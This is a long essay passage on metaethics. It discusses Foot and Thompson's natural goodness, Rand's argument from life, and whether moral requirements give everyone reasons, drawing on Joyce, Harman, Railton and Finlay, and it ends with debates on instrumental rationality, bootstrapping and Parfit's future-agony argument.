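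This is a good account of what is wrong with many dictatorships, whose rulers often end up badly informed because people are afraid to tell them things. It is less convincing for the planters, who knew that their slaves wanted to be free but didn't see this as a problem to be solved by freeing them. To say that the planters failed to learn, we have to assume that their society ought to have remedied the slaves' misery.

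A related criticism concerns where one form of life ends and another begins. In a city with rich suburbs and a slum, the suburbs may run smoothly because the slum supplies low-paid cleaners and guards. If the suburbs and the slum are two forms of life, the first is doing well and the second is failing, but if they are one, low wages are a solution for some of its members and a problem for others. Jaeggi's description of forms of life as connected practices favours treating the city as one. That seems right, since suburban residents couldn't live as they do without the slum. But treating the city as one form of life doesn't settle whose complaints show that it is failing.

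The reviewer also asks who does the learning. Jaeggi rejects the idea that a society is a collective mind, but finds it "unsatisfactory" to choose between that idea and the view that a society's learning is merely the sum of what individuals learn. The question matters because different people draw different lessons from the same crisis. After Turner's rebellion, some Virginians argued for gradual emancipation and others for stricter laws, and the second group won.

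Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, doubts that the method can work at all. She argues that anyone who criticises a society without external standards must rely on an implausible theory of what societies are, a flawed theory of what makes norms binding, or both. The slave society illustrates both difficulties, because a critic has to find a norm against slavery in the slaveholders' practices and then explain why it has more authority than the other norms she finds there.

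Immanent criticism can still show clansmen that revenge endangers their families, and believers in the Declaration of Independence that they should not own slaves. But a slave's suffering shows that his society is failing by its own criteria only if those criteria count him among the people the society is supposed to serve. Douglass could argue from American principles that slaves were among them. Stephens had given up those principles, so to argue against him Douglass needed a standard that did not depend on any constitution, such as what any human being needs in order to live well.

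## Standards set by the kind of creature an agent is

In an example from Thompson's *The Representation of Life* (1995), a human being who can't see that a tomato has ripened has something wrong with their eyes, but a cat that can't see it doesn't. The standard comes from the kind of animal each of them is. Neither chose it, and it applies whether or not they care about tomatoes. Philippa Foot came to believe that moral standards apply to people in the same way. She held that someone who sees no reason to be just has something wrong with his practical reason, his ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

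### Why Foot changed her mind

This was Foot's third attempt to explain why people should be just even when they would benefit from injustice. In *Moral Beliefs* (1959), she argued that everyone needs the virtues, much as they need working limbs, because everyone depends on other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she abandoned this argument partly because of the "tight corner", a situation in which being just requires a great sacrifice. By 1972 she thought that moral requirements give reasons only to people who care about things such as justice.

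Foot later explained that her mistake had been to hold "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action" and to take for granted that reasons must rest on the agent's desires. In the same passage, quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she adds that her critics rightly accused her of making right and wrong objective but reintroducing subjectivity through her account of reasons.

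Her 1972 view also made an exception for self-interest. She thought that people have reason to look after their own interests even if they don't want to, so a young man who doesn't care what happens to him at sixty still has a reason not to ruin his health. If self-interest can give reasons without desire, perhaps other things can too. According to Philosophy Press, she later held that there is no logical reason to count self-interest as more of a reason than a child's needs. This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the young man's reason but denies that a child's needs give one. Bernard Williams could reject both reasons if nothing the young man already cares about would lead him to look after himself.

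### How a wolf can be defective

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot builds on the work of Michael Thompson, her former student. Thompson studied sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs", which are common in field guides and nature documentaries. He calls them *natural-historical judgements* and thinks they describe a *life form*, which is the way creatures of a certain kind live. The sentence about the wolf isn't about a particular wolf, and it doesn't mean that all or even most wolves hunt in packs. Similarly, "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, although most mayflies die long before they can breed.

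These judgements support one another. For example, a plant has flowers of a certain shape to attract certain insects, and the insects spread its pollen. The judgements also affect how we describe individuals. Much the same thing happens when a bacterium divides and when a human skin cell divides, but only the bacterium is reproducing.

Thompson then offers a rule for finding defects: if the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F. The rule would not work if "the S is F" only meant that most of them are. If most cats in a village were ginger, a black one would be unusual but not defective.

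*Apprehending Human Form* (Thompson 2007) gives the example of an expert who finds a tiny jellyfish with very short tentacles and takes it for a deformed member of a species she knows. When she finds that the reef is full of similar jellyfish, she concludes that the first was a healthy member of a new species and that she had been judging it by the wrong standard. Thompson calls the judgement that a creature is defective an "immanent critique", because the standard comes from what the creature is. This standard applies even to a creature that professes no principles, whereas Rahel Jaeggi's immanent critic of a university relies on a principle that its members profess.

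Foot adds a condition to Thompson's rule, that an animal is defective for lacking a typical trait only if the trait matters to how its species lives. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but a bird without one is not defective if it gets on just as well. Wolves, however, live by hunting together, so a wolf that eats what the pack kills but never joins the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed. As Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2* explains, Foot judges animals by the normal habitat of their species, so a wolf that couldn't hunt would be defective even in a zoo, where it wouldn't need to.

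Some critics doubt that this picture fits modern biology, which explains organisms by genes and populations that change through natural selection. Defenders reply that biologists can't distinguish an animal that is eating from one that happens to have something beneficial fall into its mouth without some idea of how animals of its kind live. This seems right about eating. But Clewell (2011), in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, objects that Foot assumes without argument that nature is divided into fixed kinds. Clewell adds that even if it is, these kinds may tell us less about how humans should live than about how oaks should grow.

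### Why humans need promises

To apply the theory to humans, Foot uses Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of an *Aristotelian necessity*, something that creatures of a certain kind need in order to live well. Bees need a colony, for example, and humans need to be able to rely on one another. Much of what humans need from other people can't be obtained by force or affection. A farmer who has to plant in spring and harvest in autumn needs to know in spring that her neighbours will help, and promises make this possible. Eckert (2025) stresses that this claim about human needs is not a sociological observation, so a survey showing that most people broke their promises would not refute it.

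Foot tells a story about the explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day the servant was asleep and Maclay badly wanted a picture for his research. The servant would never have known, but Maclay kept his promise. Breaking it might have harmed nobody. But people need to be able to rely on promises even while they are asleep, and they can't rely on a man who keeps his word only when breaking it would do harm.

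David Gauthier tried to show that a person who keeps such promises gains by being that sort of person. Foot doesn't need to show this. Hume's sensible knave is like the wolf that skips the hunt. He may live comfortably, but he lacks a disposition that human beings need. Peter Geach made the same point by comparing virtues to bees' stings, which bees need even though a bee may die when it uses its sting.

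### The farm boy from the Sudetenland

In *Rationality and Goodness*, Foot (2004) asks what theory could show that it was rational for a farm boy from the Sudetenland and his friend to choose death over joining the SS. In February 1944, the boy wrote to his parents that the two of them had been condemned to death for refusing to join, and that they would both rather die than stain their consciences with the SS's deeds.

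Theories based on present desires can't easily explain why it was rational for the boy to choose hanging over joining the SS. He said he would rather die, but if that were enough, any choice would be rational just because someone made it. He presumably still wanted to live and was afraid of being hanged. Theories based on long-term self-interest do no better. He might have suffered terrible remorse in the SS, but Foot thinks it is special pleading to insist that this must outweigh the rest of his life. So when she says that humans need justice to flourish, she doesn't mean that every just person is better off for being just.

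Foot takes her answer from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who asks why rationality would matter so much if it could recommend something as shameful as joining the SS. She concludes that if a theory of rationality makes the boy's choice look irrational, we should reject the theory. Philosophers usually start with a theory of rationality and then try to show that moral action fits it. Foot thinks we already test theories against our judgments about prudence. We call it foolish to ruin one's future for a passing whim, and if a theory of reasons can't explain why, we look for a better theory.

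Other reasons can still override moral ones. Foot counts desires, self-interest, friendship and family as sources of reasons alongside justice and charity. A captured soldier may lie to save himself, and someone may break a trivial promise to take a chance he has hoped for all his life.

Foot is writing for people who are sure that the boy acted well but can't see how his action was rational. Quinn's argument should help them, but it will not help with the knave, who can accept Foot's use of the word "rational" and say that he only wanted to know how to get rich.

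### A wolf that can reason

John McDowell raised the best-known objection in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), before Foot's book came out. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It still feels the usual urge to join the hunt, but can now ask why it should. If we tell it that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and then point out that it could idle through the hunt and still take a share of the meat. McDowell adds that what is true of a kind need not be true of each member. Human beings have thirty-two teeth, but it doesn't follow that any particular person does. Likewise, wolves may need to cooperate even though this wolf does not.

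The wolf might not care that it would be a defective wolf. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, reply that Foot's theory doesn't derive our other obligations from an obligation to be a good specimen. A woman who reasons well pays her debt because she owes it. Facts about human life explain why this is good reasoning, but she doesn't need them as a motive. Their reply resembles the one given to David Enoch's shmagent, who asks why he should be an agent. The wolf is already using its reason to ask its question, and that reason can work well or badly.

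This answers the wolf's demand for a further reason, but it leaves open whether such a wolf reasons well when it thinks of the pack or when it thinks only of feeding itself. Thompson accepts that there could be creatures whose practical reason only finds means to their ends. He also thinks Foot should accept that injustice might not be a vice in Martians. Her theory therefore gives every human being a reason to be just, but it doesn't give one to every possible agent.

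He argues that humans are not like those creatures, because we call people's choices unreasonable without first asking what they want. This practice is some evidence for his view, but in 1972 Foot herself thought that people might feel bound by morality only because of strict teaching. In *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, Hendley (2009) argues that McDowell needs something like Foot's account of human life to support his claim that a good upbringing teaches people to see real reasons.

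### Traits that are natural and nasty

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This seems to be part of how lions live, so by Thompson's rule a male that spared the cubs might be defective. This kind of judgment is more worrying for humans, who may also have evolved to distrust strangers, take revenge and cheat when nobody is looking. Chrisoula Andreou, whom Hendley quotes, concludes that by default we should regard "being a mixed moral type" as naturally sound. If she is right, the knave, who is honest most of the time, may be a healthy human being.

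Foot distinguishes functions from adaptations. Calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the history of a species, while its function is what it does in the lives of the species' members now. Revenge may have helped our ancestors to survive without helping anyone to live well today. This distinction deals with traits that have outlived their usefulness, but not with traits that are still useful, such as cub-killing in lions.

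Her better reply is that human good is not just survival and reproduction. She says that an inability to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them need not be. Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a similar theory, judges social animals by how well their traits serve four ends: individual survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. Cruelty to members of one's own group does badly by this test, but cruelty to outsiders might do well unless the group includes all of humanity, and biology doesn't show that it does.

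### Whether human needs are already moral

Foot doesn't claim to start from a morally neutral idea of flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that critics misread her when they take her to be arguing that morality helps people survive and reproduce. But if we need moral judgement to decide what a good human life is, the theory can't explain morality in non-moral terms. Thompson accepts this. He says that people know from the inside that justice gives reasons, because treating justice as a reason is part of the human form of life. They don't discover it by studying humans as one might study jellyfish, and in the end their confidence in it must be "groundless". Callicles, who argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that conventional justice cripples the strong, could accept Thompson's whole account of life forms and disagree only about what human life is like.

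Some human needs are fairly uncontroversial, so this problem is easy to exaggerate. In her paper on euthanasia, Foot lists not having to work far beyond one's capacity, having the support of a family or community, more or less satisfying one's hunger, having hopes for the future, and being able to rest at night. A planter could see that his slaves lacked many of these things without first agreeing that slavery was wrong. Frederick Douglass could therefore appeal to such needs even when arguing with people who had rejected the Declaration of Independence.

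It is harder to show that the slaves' needs gave the planter a reason to free them. Levy (2009) argues that even if Foot has described a real kind of goodness, it can't serve as a foundation for practical rationality. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* likewise argues that Foot and her allies make too much of the way we evaluate plants. A gardener may know what makes a kudzu vine flourish and use that knowledge to kill it. The planter may know just as well what his slaves need. Foot would say that he reasons badly if this doesn't move him, but that judgement about which considerations should move people doesn't follow from the list of needs.

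### Rand's argument from life

The novelist Ayn Rand also tried to derive morality from the nature of living things, in *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961). She argued that only living things can have values, because only they can live or die. An indestructible robot that nothing could affect would have nothing to gain or lose. She concluded that each creature's own life is its ultimate value, because life makes values possible. On her view, humans survive by using reason, so they should live by their own thought and work, and not by robbing other people.

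Robert Nozick objected in *On the Randian Argument* (1971) that life could be necessary for having values without being valuable itself. Only someone who is ill can value getting better, but that doesn't make it good to be ill. He also asked why a person couldn't survive well by living off others, as long as enough of them kept working.

In *Nozick on the Randian Argument* (1978), Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen defended Rand by replying that life is not just a precondition for pursuing what people value, because living consists in that pursuit. The life in question is also a human life, not bare survival. This is a good answer to the comparison with illness, but it makes Rand's theory depend, as Foot's does, on an account of living well as a human being. On Rand's theory, a contented bandit should give up robbery only if it is bad for his own life, whereas Foot can call him defective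 without claiming that he would be better off honest.

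## Whether a moral requirement must give everyone a reason

Most people would say that a contented bandit ought not to rob travellers, and many would add that he has a reason to stop even if honesty would serve none of his goals. But if a moral requirement must give everyone a reason to comply, and he has no reason to stop, then he is doing nothing wrong.

### Why it seems that it must

We don't take back "you ought not to torture him" when we learn that the torturer enjoys his work and doesn't care about morality, though we would take back advice about trains if the traveller decided to stay at home. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, reviews the evidence philosophers draw from such cases. Richard Joyce, for example, points out that we would still condemn what Caligula or Charles Manson did even if we were sure they had no moral concerns at all.

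By itself this proves little, because, as Foot pointed out, the rules of etiquette also apply to people who dislike them. Joyce's argument from blame is stronger. He thinks that to blame someone is to judge that he failed to respond to reasons that had authority over him. We blame murderers regardless of what they want, so we must think that moral reasons have authority over people regardless of what they want. Joyce adds that we would be uncomfortable calling a murder morally unacceptable while saying that the murderer had no reason to refrain and did what, all things considered, he ought to have done.

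Finlay doubts that blame works like this. Someone who never saves for old age ignores a good reason, but we usually think him foolish rather than blameworthy. Finlay suggests that we blame people when they know they are damaging something that matters to us and don't care. This would also explain why we excuse animals and people who didn't know what they were doing. It's a good account of condemnation, but it fits less well with the way people confront a wrongdoer and ask how he could have done such a thing, as if there were something he should have seen. Finlay has some sympathy for the view that judgements of blame are mistaken, but he thinks an act could still be wrong even if they were.

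### Authority without moral facts

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), accepts that things can be good or bad by a given standard. Judges can grade apples correctly, and an act can meet or violate the standards of a particular moral code. But in a passage that Finlay quotes, Mackie says that people who make moral claims also mean to demand action absolutely, whatever anyone wants, prefers or chooses.

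Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, sets out the argument that Joyce builds on this idea:

1. Moral claims imply that there are requirements that bind people independently of their desires and of the rules of any institution.
2. No defensible account of such requirements exists.
3. Moral claims are therefore untrue.

The mention of institutions excludes rules like those of etiquette. Suppose the rules of gladiatorial combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. The rule applies to a captive who never wanted to fight, but if throwing sand would save his life, he has no reason to obey it. Joyce thinks moral requirements, unlike this rule, are supposed to give everyone they apply to a reason to obey.

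Mackie and Joyce both deny that anything gives everyone a reason regardless of their desires. Mackie holds that an agent's reasons consist of the agent's desires and facts about what would satisfy them. Joyce bases reasons on the desires an agent would have if better informed, but he thinks these still depend on the agent's actual desires.

In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce compares moral talk with talk of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned. They said soot was made almost entirely of it. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so this was false, however carefully they had studied soot. In the same way, an error theorist thinks "slavery is wrong" is false. An error theorist also rejects the claim that slavery is morally permitted, because that is a moral claim too. They can still hate slavery and fight to abolish it.

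Some scholars doubt that Mackie held this view. Ridge, in *Reinventing Ethics*, argues that Mackie's account of words such as "good" and "ought" gives them meanings that contain no error. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* denies that he was any kind of moral nihilist. Joyce's argument doesn't depend on who is right about Mackie.

### Requirements only for those who can be moved

Gilbert Harman agrees that a moral requirement has to give a reason to anyone it binds, and concludes that it binds fewer people than we think. In a 1975 article, published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman 2015), he argues that morality arises when people tacitly agree on how to treat one another. On this view, it makes sense to call an act wrong only in relation to such an agreement, just as it makes sense to call a dog large only in comparison to something. The same dog can be large for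 a chihuahua and small for a dog in general.

Harman applies this only to *inner judgements*, his term for judgements that someone ought to do something or that it was wrong of him to do it. He analyses the moral "ought" as a relation between an agent, an act, the considerations that bear on the act, and certain motivating attitudes. Saying that the agent ought to do something means roughly that, given those attitudes and considerations, the agent has most reason to do it. Normally the speaker assumes that the agent and the audience share these attitudes.

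Suppose a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated has to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The killer grew up respecting only members of the "family", and moral arguments make him laugh. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him. We can even say that the killing is wrong, if we are judging the event and not saying that it is wrong *of him*.

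Harman says much the same about Hitler. He thinks it sounds odd, and somehow too weak, to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. We would rather say that Hitler was evil. Harman argues that the scale of the crime isn't the only reason for this. He describes Stalin as an admirer might see him, as someone who dreaded killing millions of people but did it because he thought the alternative was even worse. It sounds more natural to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it. Harman concludes that the inner judgement is odd in Hitler's case because moral considerations couldn't have motivated him.

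A simpler explanation is that "Hitler ought not to have done it" is an understatement, which can still be true. It sounds weak because nobody needs to be told, whereas Stalin, as his admirer sees him, faced what he took to be a hard choice, and someone might really wonder whether he chose rightly.

In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky makes a similar point about the hired killer. Telling the killer that he ought not to shoot Ortcutt is useless, but it isn't senseless in the way that telling a car it ought not to have hit a pedestrian would be. Lomasky imagines discussing the case with an earnest Kantian who hates murder but worries that the killer has promised to carry it out. Saying "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" would help the Kantian, and it would be about the same man. This seems right, and it suggests that Harman has confused when moral remarks are worth making with when they are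 true.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives a further argument that doesn't depend on what sounds odd. He contrasts moral demands with legal ones. A law applies to everyone in a territory, whether or not they have a compelling reason to obey it. He thinks a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, poor reasoning or a defect such as confusion. He admits that he can't prove this. He also thinks that some professional criminals are clear-headed and well informed but see nothing wrong with killing for gain, so on his view the demand not to kill doesn't apply to them. Many readers will be surer that it does apply to them than they are of Harman's assumption about when moral demands apply.

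### Wrong even without a reason

Harman finds it odd to say that Hitler morally ought not to have acted as he did. On his account this claim is false, although we can still judge Hitler to be thoroughly evil. Railton finds that combination much stranger than the claim Harman rejects. He also points out that if moral requirements bound only people with a reason to obey them, anyone could escape his duties "by the simple expedient of having knavish desires".

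Railton uses logic to show how an "ought" can apply to someone who has no reason to comply. Suppose a man has confused two people he once knew, and so has two contradictory beliefs about one of them somewhere in his memory. Logically, he ought not to hold both. But checking all his beliefs for contradictions would take enormous effort, and this one may never matter. Railton says the man may have no more reason to hunt for it than to leave suburban New Jersey to hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp, in case he is ever stranded there unarmed.

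One could insist that the man has a tiny reason to find the contradiction. Railton replies that we could then just as easily find that everyone has a tiny reason to be moral, and the claim that morality gives everyone a reason would no longer be interesting.

Lewis White Beck compared ethics with logic to show that morality can have authority without proof. Railton's comparison shows that even logic doesn't always give people a reason to do what it requires. There are still good general grounds for caring about logic, since contradictions can't be true. Railton thinks there are also good general grounds for caring about morality, since moral conduct is rational from an impartial point of view. But nobody would condemn the man for his muddled memories, whereas some of Hitler's subordinates were hanged. The comparison shows that an "ought" can apply to someone who has no reason to follow it,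 but it doesn't show that such an "ought" can justify severe blame.

David Brink defends a similar position in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He argues that there could be an *amoralist*, who recognises that something is morally required but is indifferent to it. Some philosophers reply that such a person uses moral words in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" he only means "what other people call wrong". But an amoralist might believe that eating meat is very wrong, although no one around him does, and eat it anyway. He can't mean that other people call it wrong, because they don't. Hume's sensible knave, as Railton describes him, is also indifferent to a standard he fully understands.

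This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that moral judgements always motivate. It is less effective against Joyce, because someone can be indifferent to a reason they have. Brink also argues that whether people have reason to be moral depends on what morality demands, what reasons are and what people are like, so we can't find out just by examining the concept of morality. Joyce denies this, and could say that the amoralist has stopped believing in part of what other people mean by "wrong".

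### Ends that go without saying

Finlay accepts that nothing has authority over people regardless of what they care about, but he denies that moral claims imply otherwise. On his view, every "ought" is relative to some end, which speakers often leave unstated because it is obvious. A rugby captain telling his team what they ought to do next doesn't have to add "if you want to score". The end behind a moral claim might be preventing suffering or promoting human wellbeing.

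This end belongs to the people making the judgement, and the person they are judging may not share it. That explains why "you ought not to torture him" still applies when the torturer says he doesn't care, because torture still causes suffering. Finlay says we can agree that Manson acted wrongly without thinking that this gave Manson a reason to stop, just as we can agree that an apple is bad without thinking that its badness has any authority over the apple.

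Joyce objects that this makes moral condemnation far too timid. He imagines a judge at the Nuremberg trials who begins, "According to our standards ...". Finlay agrees that this would be scandalous but gives two reasons why his theory doesn't recommend it. First, speakers who leave the end unstated talk as if everyone shared it, which is a way of demanding that everyone should. A judge who adds the preface withdraws that demand. Second, the preface changes the subject, because the original claim was about what the Nazis did to human wellbeing, which was terrible whatever standards anyone held.

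Finlay then argues that even if everyone believed in absolute moral authority, their moral claims could still be true. Suppose an ancient sailor sees one ship at anchor and another drifting, and says that only the second has moved. If he believes that motion is absolute rather than relative to something else, his theory of motion is wrong, but it would be absurd to say that he is wrong about the ships.

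Joyce accepts this about motion but thinks morality is more like witchcraft, because absolute authority is the whole point of moral talk. Finlay answers by looking at what leads people to apply each word. They call someone a witch only if they think she has supernatural powers. They say a ship has moved when they see its position change relative to the sea or the shore, and they call torture wrong when they see what it does to things they care about. This seems a fair description of most moral judgements, though someone who believes torture is wrong because God forbids it might not accept it as a description of his own.

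Finlay's theory has more trouble with people whose ultimate ends conflict. If Alexander Stephens cared above all about keeping white people in power, he could have said that freeing the slaves was wrong, and relative to that end he would have been right. Frederick Douglass could have called it right, relative to human wellbeing, without contradicting Stephens. Finlay thinks such cases are rarer than they look, since people who argue about abortion or race usually search for a premise they share. When there is none, he says, they are pressing opposing demands on each other. But most people who condemn slavery think that Stephens was also mistaken.

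### What each side gives up

Suppose that nothing Hitler cared about, however well informed he was, counted against ordering the genocide. The four theories then give these answers:

| | Was it wrong of him? | Did he have a reason not to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joyce | No, because nothing is morally wrong | No |
| Harman | We can't properly say so, though he was evil | No |
| Railton | Yes | No |
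| Finlay | Yes, relative to an end such as human wellbeing | No |

Railton and Finlay hold that there are moral facts but accept that these have less authority than many people believe. Joyce insists that moral facts would need the authority people attribute to them, and so denies that there are any. Harman accepts both the facts and their authority, but only for people who share the relevant commitments, so his account exempts the worst criminals from the requirements they break.

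Joyce thinks the authority is part of what moral words mean, but he doesn't believe that anything has it. His position therefore won't satisfy someone who is appalled by the idea that Hitler had no reason to stop. As Finlay points out, Joyce's own theory of reasons commits him to saying that some murderers did what they ought, all things considered, to have done. Joyce's row has the same "no" in the last column as Railton's, so anyone who objects to that answer has the same objection to both.

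Much of this dispute is therefore about the meaning of "moral". Finlay says that he and the error theorists basically agree about what the world contains, but disagree about whether it is enough to make some moral claims true. Physicists faced a similar choice when they split the atom, since "atom" had meant something that can't be divided. They kept the word and dropped the assumption, rather than announce that there were no atoms. Harman prefers to revise moral words, as Einstein revised "simultaneous", rather than abandon them, as people abandon racist terms once they see what the terms presuppose.

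Moral terms may not have a single meaning. In *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, Bloomfield objects that Joyce assumes a modern and peculiarly social idea of morality, on which it requires people to act against their own interests. Someone who thinks of ethics as the study of how to live well may never have supposed that people are morally required to do things when they have nothing to gain. Speakers may also differ in what they mean. If a listener takes "that's wrong" to imply that the wrongdoer has a reason to stop, Railton can say something true and still mislead her, unless he explains what he means.

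How we choose to use words won't settle whether the answers in the last column are correct. All four philosophers assume that a person has no reason to avoid an act if none of their goals, actual or improved, count against it. If that assumption is wrong, Hitler had a reason to stop regardless of what he wanted, and morality could have the authority that Joyce looked for and didn't find.

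## Whether goals are what give reasons their force

The second of the three conflicting claims is the assumption that a person's reasons depend on that person's goals. Critics object that goals couldn't give anyone a reason without a principle that doesn't itself depend on goals. They also give the counterexample of people whose goals seem to give them no reason to avoid their own agony.

### Not caring about being rational

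Suppose Nadia wants to keep her teeth and knows she needs a filling, but never rings the dentist. A friend tells her she ought to. This "ought" would no longer apply if she stopped caring about her teeth, but it would still apply if she said she had no wish to be rational. The principle that people ought to take the means to their ends seems to apply to her whether or not she wants to follow it. If so, a philosopher who accepts this principle needs a reason to reject other requirements that don't depend on what people want, such as the requirement not to steal.

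In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Jean Hampton argues that we can't make sense of instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority. Many of her opponents are naturalists, who believe only in things that science can study and think this rules out authoritative moral facts. In the chapter *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science*, she replies that their conception of science and their argument against objective moral theories both assume that the rules of scientific reasoning have authority. For example, when a naturalist says that we ought to accept the simplest explanation, the claim is meant to apply to people whether or not they like simplicity.

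This is awkward for most naturalists, but Railton can accept the comparison with science. He thinks that what it is rational for someone to believe also depends on that person's ends, so however strong the evidence for a scientific theory, someone could reject it without being irrational. He treats whether a belief is well supported as a separate question, decided by an external test such as whether a reliable process produced it. A man who dreads learning of his wife's affair may be rational to avoid the evidence, but his belief that she is faithful is still badly supported. Railton's position is consistent and matches what he says about morality. The drawback is that he can tell a man who ignores the evidence for evolution that his beliefs are unwarranted, but not always that he has a reason to change them.

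### Whether ends need authority of their own

Christine Korsgaard makes a more ambitious argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She concludes that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), Hubin sets out Korsgaard's case against followers of Hume as one dilemma inside another.

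If a person's ends are whatever his conduct shows him to be pursuing, he can never fail to pursue them. A principle requiring him to pursue his ends then gives him no guidance, because he can't break it. Hubin compares such a principle to the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that even the stars obey him but will order a sunset only for the time his almanac predicts.

A follower of Hume therefore has to distinguish a person's ends from what the person does, and Korsgaard sees two ways to do this. One is to say that a person's ends are what they have reason to want, which gives up the idea that reasons come from wants. The other is to say that the ends are what the person "really wants", even when something else tempts them. But this implies that people ought to pursue what they really want, which is a requirement about ends rather than means.

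Hubin thinks the distinction itself is easy to draw. Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace because she thinks this will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but in fact only standing up to her mother would work. An instrumental theory can imply that Amelia should stop keeping the peace. If a healthy relationship is impossible and she keeps wasting effort on it, the theory can even imply that she should stop wanting it, so that she can achieve her other ends.

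The harder problem is where the reasons come from in the first place. Hubin puts it as three claims:

1. Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
2. An end can't pass on a reason unless there is a reason for the end.
3. Reason can't assess ultimate ends in themselves.

Together these claims imply that practical reason never endorses anything. Hubin rejects the second by analogy with H. L. A. Hart's theory of law. A parking regulation may be valid because a council made it under powers granted by statute. Eventually the chain ends in a basic rule that a society simply accepts. Hart said that this rule is neither valid nor invalid, just as the standard metre bar in Paris, the ultimate test of measurements in metres, is neither correct nor incorrect. On Hubin's view, an act is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to what the agent values for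 its own sake, and those values need no further backing.

This stops the regress, but it has a drawback, which Hubin openly accepts. His "reasons" are considerations that count from the agent's own standpoint, and he allows that we often evaluate acts from other standpoints. People can agree that they have a legal reason to do something and correctly think it unimportant. Similarly, Hubin says he would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons their values give them. A philosopher who defends the second claim in this way can't argue that moral requirements lack some further authority that goals have.

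Warren Quinn doubted that goals give reasons their force. He imagined having a peculiar disposition to turn on any radio he saw was off, and couldn't see how this gave him even a weak reason to turn one on. Hubin replies that being disposed to do something isn't enough for valuing it, since people are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings without valuing doing so. But Hubin suspects that Quinn would still see no reason to turn on radios even if he also regretted every one he had to leave off and was delighted whenever one came on.

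Railton's point that people who have an end see some reason to act on it helps with Nadia's case but does less to answer Quinn. If Railton is right, Nadia doesn't need a separate principle that she should care about the means to keeping her teeth, because seeing some point in ringing the dentist is part of wanting to keep them. But this shows only that people treat their ends as giving them reasons. A man with a vendetta sees a reason to kill his enemy, and we can still ask whether he has one.

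Finlay denies that there is any such principle of reason. He argues in *Against All Reason?* that we would have to be able to reasonably expect people to follow it, that they would also have to be able to break it, and that no version meets both conditions. For example, people can break a rule requiring them to take whatever means would actually work, but we can't reasonably expect them to follow it when they don't know what would work. It is more reasonable to expect people to pursue what they most want, but someone who seems not to may want something else more, in which case she hasn't broken the rule. On Finlay's view, Korsgaard and Hampton therefore have no principle to build on, and he offers a desire-based account instead.

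### Buying poison

If ends give reasons, it may be too easy to create reasons by adopting ends. Suppose that Victor decides to murder his aunt and knows that he will need poison. If everyone with an end ought to take the means to it, he ought to buy poison. His decision alone would have given him a reason he didn't have yesterday. Philosophers call this the *bootstrapping* problem, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

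John Broome answered it in *Normative Requirements* (1999) by looking at what the "ought" covers. Compare two ways of stating the principle:

- If Victor intends to kill his aunt and believes that he must buy poison to do it, then he ought to intend to buy poison.
- Victor ought to make the following true: if he intends to kill his aunt and believes that he must buy poison to do it, he intends to buy poison.

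Given the facts about Victor, the first version implies that he ought to intend to buy poison. The second doesn't, because he can satisfy it by giving up his plan to murder. Broome accepts only the second, which requires people to keep their ends, means and beliefs consistent. Similarly, suppose a woman believes that all swans are white and that the bird in front of her is a swan, but can see that it is black. She should drop one of those two beliefs rather than conclude that the bird is white.

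In *Hypothetical Imperatives*, Schroeder (2012) separates particular hypothetical imperatives from the general principle behind them. Broome's answer lets us keep a general principle and still deny that Victor ought to buy poison. But Nadia satisfies his principle equally well whether she rings the dentist or stops caring about her teeth, so it doesn't support the claim that her goal gives her a reason to ring.

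It doesn't help Korsgaard much either. Victor is inconsistent if he intends the murder, believes that he needs poison and doesn't intend to buy it, even though nothing requires him to want his aunt dead. So a requirement can link means to ends even if no ends are required. Korsgaard could still ask why Victor should care about consistency, and philosophers disagree about the answer. Sylvan argues in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that part of practical rationality is structural and can't be reduced to a categorical imperative, to rules about belief, or to what appear to the agent to be reasons.

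### Agony that hasn't started yet

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), argues that theories based on desire leave out a reason that everyone has. He imagines knowing that some future event will cause him a period of agony, and having no desire now to avoid it, even after deliberating as well as anyone could. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines the argument, which runs as follows:

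1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve a desire that he has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. Someone could have no such desire.
4. Subjectivism is therefore false.

Many subjectivists accept that only some people have a reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say the same about a reason to avoid agony.

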